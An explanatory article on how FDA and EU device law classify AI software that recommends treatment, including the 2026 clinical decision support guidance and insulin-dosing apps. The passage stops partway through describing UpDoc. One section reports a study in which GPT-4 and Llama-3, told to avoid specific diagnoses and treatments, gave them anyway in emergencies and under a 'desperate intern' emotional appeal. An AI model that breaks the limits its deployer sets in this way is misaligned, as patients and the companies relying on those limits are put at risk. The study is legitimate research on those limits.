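# How medical-device law classifies AI that suggests treatment, and what human oversight it requires

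## What makes clinical software a medical device?

Medical-device law governs which health products companies may sell and what checks those products must pass first. It developed around physical products such as pacemakers, scalpels and blood glucose meters, and it now also covers much software, including software that proposes a treatment for a particular patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers it under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the European Union (EU), the main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which national authorities enforce.

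The first legal question about any such software, called qualification, is whether it is a medical device at all. If it is not, device law places no duties on its maker, however heavily doctors rely on it. If it is, the second question, called classification, is which risk class it falls into. The class determines who checks the device before sale and how thoroughly. Either question can involve human oversight, meaning any legal condition that a person set limits for, check, correct or stop the software.

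Three imaginary tools will serve as examples. Tool A suggests an antidepressant and a dose after a psychiatrist enters a patient's diagnosis, symptoms and earlier medication. The psychiatrist then decides whether to prescribe it. Tool B tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take, based on a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrate in their next meal. Tool C holds conversations with a patient in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The tools differ in who receives the output and in whether a trained person sees it before the patient acts on it.

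### Definitions and intended use

The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the US definition, section 201(h)(1) of the Act. Under this definition, an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article, including its parts and accessories, is a device if it is recognised in the official US compendia of medicines and related products, if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or if its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body. The definition excludes things that work mainly by chemical action or that must be metabolised to work, which separates devices from drugs.

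The list in the US definition does not mention software, but the definition's last sentence excludes certain software functions, including some decision support for clinicians. That exclusion would be pointless unless other software could qualify as a device. The FDA calls software that qualifies a "device software function", whether it runs inside a piece of hardware or stands alone.

Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR in its original text, explicitly includes software in its definition of a medical device. The definition covers any article that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose in human beings. The listed purposes begin with "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease" and include treating or compensating for an injury or disability, and investigating or modifying a bodily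 process. As in the US, the definition excludes products that act mainly by pharmacological or metabolic means. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

Under both definitions, whether software is a device depends on the use for which its maker offers it, not on its technology. A lookup table, a statistical formula and a neural network can each be a device or not. US law calls this use the "intended use" and EU law calls it the "intended purpose". The FDA defines intended use as the product's general purpose or function, and includes in it the narrower "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients concerned. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A label that adds "for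 making incisions in the cornea" gives it a more specialised indication.

Intent in this sense depends on what the maker says about the product, not on what it privately had in mind. Under the MDR, it is determined by the label, the instructions, the promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's own continuing assessment of the clinical evidence. The FDA notes that a seller can also convey an indication orally. Medical claims in advertising count even if the label omits them.

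The same code can therefore be a device when one company sells it and not when another does. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, also treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different users or settings (*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, 2025). For example, a dose calculator for hospital specialists and the same calculator for patients at home would be two devices.

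There is good reason to define medical devices by their stated purpose, because a regulator can test a product only against such a purpose. But makers write the claims, so they have considerable control over their own legal position. The approach works well where people use a product roughly as its maker describes it. When people use a wellness product as treatment, however, the definitions give a regulator little basis to act unless the maker encouraged that use.

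What the FDA regulates in practice also depends on more than the definitions, because the agency sometimes decides not to enforce a legal requirement that applies to a product. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. For example, the FDA writes that a low-risk product intended only for general wellness "may not be actively regulated". That wording describes the agency's likely conduct but does not settle whether a particular product is a device. Under enforcement discretion, the requirement stays in force, and the FDA can change its policy without any change in the statute. A maker who relies on it therefore has a weaker position than one whose product falls outside the definition of a device.

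### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes three US classes of medical device, based on how much control is needed for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices need only "general controls", which require the maker to register with the FDA, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events, among other duties. Class II devices also need "special controls", which are usually specific to a type of device and may include performance standards, patient registries, special labelling or data that the maker must supply before sale. Class III devices need premarket approval because the lighter controls would not be enough and the device supports or sustains life, is important in preventing impairment of health, or may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

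The FDA says it has classified about 1,700 generic types of device, and a manufacturer finds a product's class by looking for the type that fits. About 74% of class I devices, which are low-risk, are exempt from premarket notification, so they don't need FDA review before sale.

Premarket notification, called 510(k) after the section of the Act, is the usual route for class II devices. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the maker must demonstrate that the new device is as safe and effective as, or "substantially equivalent" to, a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The federal rules in the eCFR, the online US Code of Federal Regulations, allow three kinds of predicate: a device legally on the market before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, and a device that itself came through the 510(k) process. The third kind makes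 chains possible, in which a maker compares a new device with a predicate that was itself compared with an earlier one.

A device of a new type has no predicate, so the Act automatically puts it in class III, even if its risks are modest. The maker can seek a lower class through a De Novo request. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes two ways to apply, either directly or after the FDA reviews a 510(k) and finds no equivalence. Either way, the maker must show that general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in class I or II and issues a new classification regulation for the whole type, with special controls if the type is in class II. Later makers can then cite the device as a predicate, so one De Novo decision can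 set the requirements for later products. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it. The maker can gather more data and try again, or apply for premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which showing equivalence to an older product normally doesn't help.

The EU has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, which are also based on intended purpose and inherent risk. Annex VIII of the MDR sets out the rules for assigning them, and Rule 11 is written for software. The larger difference from the US is that no EU agency reviews ordinary devices before sale as the FDA does. For class I, the manufacturer draws up the technical documentation and declares conformity itself, with exceptions such as sterile devices and devices with a measuring function. From class IIa upwards, the process must involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country designates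 to assess devices and that manufacturers pay for the work.

That assessment becomes more thorough as the class rises. For class IIa, it usually covers the manufacturer's quality management system and the technical documentation for at least one representative device in each category. For class IIb, the documentation check covers at least one device in each "generic device group", meaning devices with similar purposes or common technology. Class III manufacturers face the fullest assessment and must, with some exceptions, run clinical investigations on human subjects. The step from class I to class IIa probably matters most for a software company, because nobody outside the company has to examine a class I product before patients or doctors use it.

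In the EU, if a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the national authority decides. Member states also decide, case by case, whether a borderline product is a device, and the European Commission can settle either question for the whole EU. US and EU classes do not match one to one, so a US class II device may belong in any of several EU classes.

### The regulators' forum matrix

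Most device rules took shape around physical risks, such as those from how deeply an instrument enters the body or how much energy it delivers. Software that suggests a treatment can harm patients through the information it provides. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) gave regulators a common way to categorize that risk for software that is not part of a hardware device. It places software in one of four categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output has in the decision. Category IV has the highest impact.

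| State of the condition | Output informs management | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its output for an immediate or near-term action, for instance by passing it to a device that delivers therapy. It "drives" management if the output guides the next test or treatment, which includes support for the safe and effective use of a medicine. It "informs" management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering any near-term action. Image analysis that decides the treatment of an acute stroke is in category IV, while a program that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in category I. Software that suggests treatments could fall into any of these three groups, depending on whether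 its maker presents the output as a list of options, a guide to the next step or an instruction.

The rows reflect an assumption about when users can catch the software's errors. In a critical condition, the 2014 document says, time pressure may affect the user's ability to reflect on the output. In serious and non-serious conditions, the document assumes the user can detect a wrong recommendation because the pace is slower or the intervention milder. But users who have time to notice an error may still miss it, so a category could be too low where users tend to accept what the software proposes. How transparent the software's inputs and methods are to the user does not affect the category, although the document lists transparency among the factors that affect patient safety.

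The category can also depend on who uses the software. A note in the document says that a serious condition should count as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. The forum's insulin example places software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime dose in category II, because it drives the treatment of a serious condition, but does not state whether a specialist supports the patient. If none does, the note would move the software to category III.

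These categories are not legal classes, as the 2014 document states. The forum's 2025 document supplements the matrix with a more detailed description of human involvement, which distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. A non-autonomous output is one that a user considers before making a decision. A supervised output takes effect without anyone's approval, but a user monitors it and can intervene or stop the device. A conditionally autonomous output takes effect on its own only in certain cases, as when software filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. An autonomous output affects care with no user intervention. Two products in the same cell of the matrix can have different degrees of autonomy, so a person may have more opportunity to catch a mistake with one than with the other.

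### Language models and fixed functions

A language model is a generative AI system that produces text or speech in reply to open-ended input. Developers train it on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. It composes a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Nobody writes the replies in advance or lists the questions it can take. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts conventional software with generative systems, which accept open-ended requests, perform many tasks and can respond differently to similar inputs.

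The definitions of a device can cover this, since they do not depend on technology. The steps that follow are harder to apply because they suit a product with a fixed function. An insulin calculator has a few numerical inputs and one kind of output, so its maker can state its purpose in a sentence and test it across the range of values that patients will enter. Tool C could be nearly as easy to assess if its maker scripted every reply, because a reviewer could read the script. If it used a language model instead, it might help a patient with a therapy exercise and then answer a question about stopping an antidepressant, even if its intended use does not mention medication. It may also answer a question well in testing but badly when a patient words it differently.

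The forum's 2025 advice is that statements of intended use should be specific and avoid open-ended language, which is hard to follow for a product whose selling point is that people can ask it anything. Their open-endedness also makes such products harder to compare with a predicate, because two chatbots with the same stated purpose may behave quite differently. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper seeking public comment on how its methods should change, covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA's announcement of the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that such devices may bring "unique risks" compared with both traditional software and other AI-enabled devices.

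## When does the FDA leave software that suggests treatment unregulated?

Companies can sell some software that suggests treatments to clinicians without FDA review. Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against some of the rest.

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) covers clinical decision support, meaning software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. Such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

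1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
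4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Only software that meets all four criteria is exempt decision support, which the FDA calls "Non-Device CDS". Congress excluded software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest risk class. It also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services end the exemption for a software function by finding, in a final order issued after notice and a comment period, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

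The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the criteria and gives many worked examples. Guidance doesn't bind the FDA or companies, and a court could read the statute differently. But a company that acts on its own reading risks enforcement, so in practice the guidance largely determines which products go to the FDA for review.

### How the FDA reads the four criteria

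The criterion on images and signals depends on what data the software takes in. The FDA counts scans and X-rays as medical images, along with any picture the software analyses for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A "pattern" means multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so whether software is regulated can depend on how often a quantity is measured. Software can remain unregulated if it takes a laboratory blood glucose result and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes from a patient's record and suggests next steps to the clinician, such as more frequent visits. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to warn the clinician of low blood sugar is a device. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between these cases. In 2026 it added that isolated measurements, such as routine vital signs at separate visits, generally do not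 form a pattern.

Under this criterion, exempt software can still rely on an image analysis that a person or a regulated device has already done. For example, it can take a radiologist's written report as input, but not the scan itself.

The FDA asks whether "well-understood and accepted sources" support the relevance of the software's medical information to patient care. These sources include textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Software that uses a patient's diagnosis to find the current treatment guidelines for high blood pressure meets this criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a March 2026 webinar by two FDA officials, describes software that turns a radiologist's findings into a specific diagnostic recommendation. Such software fails the criterion if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted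 sources.

The criterion on recommendations limits who receives the output and what form it takes. The recipient must be a health care professional, which the FDA defines as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care. This includes nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and clinical social workers as well as physicians. The output must inform the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and it must not be a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Software that ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, can meet this criterion, but software that uses a radiologist's score of a suspected stroke patient's scan to indicate whether to start a particular drug does not. The stroke software also fails the criterion on independent review, because the decision is urgent.

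The FDA's examples for independent review include two products that differ in what the clinician can check. Both use the same kind of input and give the same kind of output to a clinician with enough time to study it. One searches a database of clinical studies and gives an oncologist a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It is exempt if it explains how its maker selected the studies, gives access to the full reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The other ranks treatments for depression from a similar database. It is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies, or show the warnings.

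### What changed in January 2026

Faruq and Deoras date the FDA's drafts to December 2017 and September 2019, and its first final guidance to September 2022. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, which is the current version. According to the history table on its last page, the reissue made a "minor correction" on two pages, deleting references to time-critical decisions that did not fit the 6 January changes. *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the September 2022 version despite the year in its title.

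The most important change in the 2026 text is a policy of enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The FDA has kept its 2022 reading of the statute, under which software offering one specific diagnosis or treatment is a device because it directs a clinician's decision rather than supporting it. The same reading applies to software that produces a treatment plan for a specific patient. The FDA's examples of software covered by the new policy include one that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, possibly including medication, which a clinician should review, revise and finalise.

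One kind of product appears to have moved from the regulated list to the exempt list. In the 2022 text, software that identified a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy was a device. The exempt list in the 2026 text includes software that tells a clinician that a patient is in the population for which the FDA has approved such a drug. The new wording describes comparing the patient with the drug's label rather than choosing a drug, but a company could probably describe much the same product either way.

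The FDA does not explain how to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The policy could apply only when a single option is medically acceptable, or whenever the software shows one option and that option is acceptable, even if others would be too. The policy's wording favours the narrower reading, but the antibiotic example fits the broader one better, since more than one antibiotic will often be suitable for an infection. A company whose software always picks one drug needs to know which reading the FDA will apply.

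In its 2022 guidance, the FDA stated that a risk score or probability for a specific disease was a specific output, so software producing one was a device. The FDA deleted that statement in 2026, but it still considers some risk scores to be devices, which it has chosen not to regulate. Faruq and Deoras present two scores as failing the criterion on recommendations but benefiting from enforcement discretion. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The other estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA continues to regulate a score that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

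The FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, as a device, but its reasoning has changed. In 2022 it counted urgency against software under both the criterion on recommendations and the one on independent review. It now counts urgency only under independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. Failing that criterion is enough to make the software a device. The policy on single recommendations does not cover this software either, because it requires software to meet every other criterion.

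The FDA is less clear about how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. Its examples of time-critical software still include a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, but the FDA doesn't specify how far ahead the tool predicts.

The FDA also changed what it says about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the 2022 text, it justified regulating single recommendations by arguing that users are more likely to accept a single output as correct than to accept an item from a list. The 2026 text drops that argument but keeps the claim that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, and it discusses the subject only under independent review. Both versions cite the same 2004 conference paper in support. The 2026 text cites no evidence that clinicians check single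 recommendations well, so the revision seems to reflect a change of policy more than new findings about users.

### Exempt software and unenforced rules

Exempt decision support software is not a device, so the FDA cannot impose device requirements on it unless Congress changes the law, the Secretary uses the order procedure, or the agency adopts a narrower reading of the criteria that the courts uphold. Software covered only by enforcement discretion is still a device in the FDA's view, and the agency can withdraw that policy by publishing new guidance.

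The FDA can also change its policy quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the January revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes that were "more than minor". The FDA could reverse those changes the same way, so a company that sells a single-recommendation tool has reason to keep the validation records it would need for an FDA submission.

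The boundary between software the statute exempts and software the FDA chooses not to regulate is open to dispute. The statutory exemption refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not set a minimum number of options. If a court decided that one recommendation is enough, single-recommendation tools that meet the other criteria would be exempt by statute and would no longer depend on the FDA's policy of restraint.

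### Too strict or too lenient?

On 6 February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, patient organisations, clinical societies, health care providers and insurers, asked the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance. According to Fox in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, the coalition argued that the FDA had ignored the plain language of the Cures Act, intruded on the states' authority over medical practice, and given the public too little opportunity to comment. It also accused the agency of avoiding the procedure Congress had provided for extending regulation when a problem appears.

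According to MedTech Dive, the coalition asked the FDA to confirm that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that software does not automatically become a device because it is used for urgent decisions. *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* (McCarty, 2023) reports that Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition asking the FDA to withdraw the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) names the current chairman of the Senate's health committee as another critic. But MedTech Dive also reported that some companies found the 2022 text useful, including Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions.

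The argument from the statute's wording is stronger for single recommendations than for urgency. The criterion on recommendations does not mention a list, and doctors often recommend a single treatment to each other without directing anyone. Congress did not mention urgency either, but it required that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which takes time. The FDA gave its rule on urgency a firmer basis in the text by moving it to the criterion on independent review.

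The coalition also argued that the FDA's record shows no public health problem with decision support. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because device law does not require makers to report malfunctions to the agency for software the law doesn't cover.

The 2026 revision partly grants the coalition's request on single recommendations and rejects its request on urgent decisions. For single recommendations, the FDA chose to hold back enforcement rather than change its reading of the statute. The law firm Cooley calls the updates "incremental" in the title of its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). That description fits the FDA's interpretation of the statute, but the revision could have a large practical effect on companies whose products suggest one treatment.

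The opposite worry is that the FDA now lets risky tools through. Goodman and Morgan (2026), two University of Maryland researchers, write in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools that probably needed FDA approval under the earlier policy could now reach clinics without it. They are especially concerned about hand-offs, the points at which software passes its conclusions to a doctor. For instance, a program that takes notes during an appointment may soon suggest diagnoses and treatments based on a conversation that the doctor does not remember in detail. The doctor could read the program's reasons and still miss an error in its account of what the patient said.

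Part of their concern is about chatbots that advise patients directly, which the exemption does not cover. Among clinicians' tools, the revision helps only software that allows independent review, so a generative product that cannot show the basis of its advice formally gains nothing. But each company decides whether its own product meets the criteria, without needing outside confirmation before sale, and the FDA might not examine that judgment until the product is in use. How much risk the 2026 text adds therefore depends on how strictly companies apply the independent-review criterion to their own products and how often the FDA checks.

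The Cures Act requires a report every two years on the kinds of software it exempted. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) is one of these reports. Software that benefits only from enforcement discretion is not exempt, so the Act does not require the reports to cover it.

### Independent review as a form of human oversight

Independent review is the main human oversight condition in the exemption. Congress allowed some software to go without FDA review on the understanding that a trained person could check each recommendation. The FDA recommends that the maker give that person:

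- the software's intended use, including the intended clinicians and patients
- the medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it, and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

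The clinician should also be able to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example by comparing the patient's details with the criteria in a guideline. Makers can use other methods that still make independent review possible, and the FDA says some makers may need to test whether users can understand the material.

In its 2026 text, the FDA asks for slightly less about the algorithm than it did in 2022, when it wanted a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now wants a summary of the general approach, in suitable detail for the user, which "could include" the logic or methods. It also advises makers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the clinician. This may make the information more usable, since a busy psychiatrist is unlikely to read a long technical file, but it also gives makers more freedom to decide what the psychiatrist sees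 first.

The independent-review condition leaves an important gap in oversight because it applies to what the maker intends and supplies, not to what the clinician does. The maker must provide the means to check a recommendation, but the exemption does not require anyone to use them, record a check or measure how often users find errors. If a hospital's doctors accepted every recommendation from an exempt product, the product would still be exempt as long as its maker had designed it for review. Experiments can test whether clinicians catch errors in the recommendations.

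Software for patients and their carers cannot qualify, even if it explains its recommendations clearly, because the statute refers only to recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA's list of devices includes a close match for Tool B, the insulin calculator. The listed software calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected physical activity. It fails the criterion on recommendations because it is not for a professional, and the criterion on independent review because the decision is time-critical. The FDA may still leave some patient software unregulated under other policies, including the one on wellness products.

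### Can a language model allow independent review?

A language model can give reasons for any treatment it recommends, but it generates those reasons by predicting text, so they are not guaranteed to be what led to the recommendation. For example, a model might suggest an antidepressant and cite the patient's poor sleep and earlier good response to a similar drug. Both reasons may be sound, but the model might have suggested the same drug without them because it is common in the training text. The review article *A future role for health applications of large language models* lists "poor inherent explainability" among the obstacles to approving these systems as medical devices.

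Whether this defeats the exemption depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. If it means the evidence that supports the recommendation, a model might qualify if it cited the current guideline and the drug's label, showed which patient details matched them, and let the psychiatrist open the sources. The psychiatrist could then judge whether the evidence supported the advice without knowing what happened inside the model. Several parts of the 2026 guidance fit this reading. The FDA gives "AI/ML techniques" as an acceptable description of a general approach, and asks makers for background on "underlying sources".

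The basis for a recommendation could instead mean the factors that produced it. The FDA's example of a mammography tool supports this reading. The tool lists follow-up options, and its maker tells the clinician that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases. The FDA still treats the tool as a device, partly because the clinician has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Under this reading, a language model's own account of its reasons may not be enough, because it may not identify the variables that influenced the recommendation.

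The evidence-based reading is easier to apply, but a well-sourced argument for a drug can be accurate and still omit a reason against it. If the model did not account for a patient's blood thinner, which can make some antidepressants riskier, its explanation would probably leave it out too. The psychiatrist would have to notice it in the patient's record. A maker could reduce this risk with a separate program that lists every relevant item in the record and checks each against the drug's label. The psychiatrist could then review results that do not depend on the model's explanation.

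A language model's output must also stay within the exemption. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 within it. They told each model that it was an unauthorised decision support tool in a doctor's office, that it could support a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry.

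In each field, the researchers first asked about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, to test whether an emotional appeal would make the model break its instructions. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each type of request. They also repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

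Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began to give specific advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment, in 100% of its replies, and Llama-3 did so in 52%. The longer prompt, which added the FDA's examples, did not change these overall rates. In reply to the intern, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 80% of cases with the short prompt and 68% with the long one, while Llama-3's rate rose from 36% to 76%.

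Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations, where Llama-3's output includes giving aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

The results give limited guidance about current products. The researchers used versions from May and October 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better. They also tested general chatbots with written instructions alone, whereas a company could add filters or restrict the output to a fixed format. They scored the replies against the 2022 guidance, but the January revision would probably not change the emergency results much, because specific advice in an emergency still fails independent review. They did not test whether the models gave clinicians information they could use to check the advice.

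The study also measured what the models did, while classification under US law depends on what the maker intends. A maker cannot show that a product is exempt just by citing an instruction in its prompt, but one device-like answer does not by itself make the product a device. But if a company knows that its tool regularly gives treatment directives in emergencies, its claim to intend only non-urgent support becomes harder to believe.

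### Classifying Tool A

A simple version of Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, would qualify for the exemption. In this version, a psychiatrist types in a patient's diagnosis, symptoms and earlier medication, and the software returns a ranked list of approved antidepressants with the doses on their labels. The software meets the first three criteria because it does not analyse an image or signal, uses ordinary medical information, and offers options to a licensed professional who has time to consider them. If it also shows the guideline and studies behind the ranking, how they match this patient, the relevant warnings and any missing data, it meets the fourth criterion by allowing independent review, and so is not a device.

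Each row of the table changes one feature of that version.

| Change to Tool A | Criterion it no longer meets | US status |
|---|---|---|
| It shows one drug and dose, and no other option is clinically appropriate | Recommendations | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| It shows one drug and dose, although others would also be appropriate | Recommendations | Device; regulated if the FDA applies the narrow reading of its policy |
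| It gives the ranking without the study reports, matching studies or warnings | Independent review | Regulated device |
| It analyses a recording of the patient's voice for signs of depression | Images and signals; medical information | Regulated device |
| It suggests drugs for a patient who needs emergency sedation | Independent review | Regulated device |
| It sends its advice to the patient instead of the psychiatrist | Recommendations | Device; regulated unless another FDA policy covers it |

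As first described, Tool A suggests one antidepressant and one dose, so the FDA would consider it a device. It is unclear whether the agency would regulate it, because several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient. Its maker could argue that the antibiotic example allows software to pick one suitable drug from several. It would be safer to show the alternatives and explain their ranking, which would bring the tool back within the statute's exclusion from the device definition.

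If Tool A analysed a file of the patient's genetic variants to predict how the patient would respond to a drug, it would be a device, because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns. But the agency accepts a discrete result from an authorised genetic test as medical information when it is used as the test's label directs. A psychiatrist who typed in such a result could therefore give the software much the same information without making it a device.

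Replacing the ranking method with a language model would not by itself change Tool A's status, because none of the criteria excludes a technology. The maker would have to show that the psychiatrist could check each recommendation against real sources and the patient's record, and that the tool reliably gave only non-urgent advice to professionals. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so if a conversational version also answered patients' questions, that function would be a device even if the psychiatrist's version stayed exempt.

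## How does the FDA classify and clear treatment software that it does regulate?

For each type of device that it has classified, the FDA has a classification regulation, a short entry in the Code of Federal Regulations that describes the type and gives its class. The FDA sorts products more finely with three-letter product codes. For 510(k) clearance, a product must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If no existing type fits, the maker can file a De Novo request.

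Makers of software that recommends insulin doses have used both routes, so two regulations now cover such software. The two require different evidence.

### Two regulations for insulin software

The text of the older regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 868.1890*, describes a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a device that calculates normal lung-function values from empirical equations. It does not mention insulin, but the FDA's *Product Classification* database puts drug-dose calculators under this regulation, in class II. Software that supports the resuscitation of burn patients also has a product code under it. The FDA probably groups these products because they all turn patient data into a treatment-related number. The regulation refers to "performance standards" but lists no special controls.

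The newer regulation came from a De Novo request. On 17 August 2017 DreaMed Diabetes, an Israeli company, asked the FDA to classify its Advisor Pro software, and the agency put it in class II on 12 June 2018. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) wrote the decision into the Code as 21 CFR 862.1358. The new type covers devices that use glucose measurements, including those from a continuous glucose monitor, to recommend changes to a patient's insulin. The FDA identified five risks, such as extreme dose changes and corrupted data, and matched each with special controls. Among other things, the maker must:

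- provide "robust data" showing that the recommendations are clinically valid
- show that users understand the recommendations and interpret them appropriately
- justify the accuracy it requires from glucose monitors and other sources of data
- have a strategy for reducing dosing errors and limiting the harm from any that remain
- name the compatible insulins and describe the device's limitations in the labelling

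The device must also not be intended for automated insulin dosing, such as direct software control of an insulin pump. A later product that does not meet these conditions falls into class III instead.

On 18 November 2025, the FDA cleared Dexcom's Smart Basal under the newer regulation. Five weeks later it cleared UpDoc, another app that recommends insulin doses, under the older one. UpDoc can also take readings from a continuous glucose monitor, and neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's summary of its decision explains why the two apps fall under different regulations. The likeliest reason is UpDoc's predicate, the existing device its maker compared it with. That device was the d-Nav System, which the FDA had already classified as a drug-dose calculator.

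The special control on clinical validity applied to Dexcom's product but not to UpDoc, because the two fall under different regulations. The FDA can ask for clinical data in any 510(k), but the older regulation, which covers UpDoc, does not itself require them.

### How UpDoc sets a dose

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, made by a California company of the same name. It is the closest real counterpart of Tool B, the insulin calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc (K253281) describes a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application consists of a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service".

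The clinician uses the portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. They also set safety instructions for non-emergency high or low blood sugar. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses taken, by typing or by talking to the agent. The cloud application calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings, and the agent can pass the instruction to the patient.

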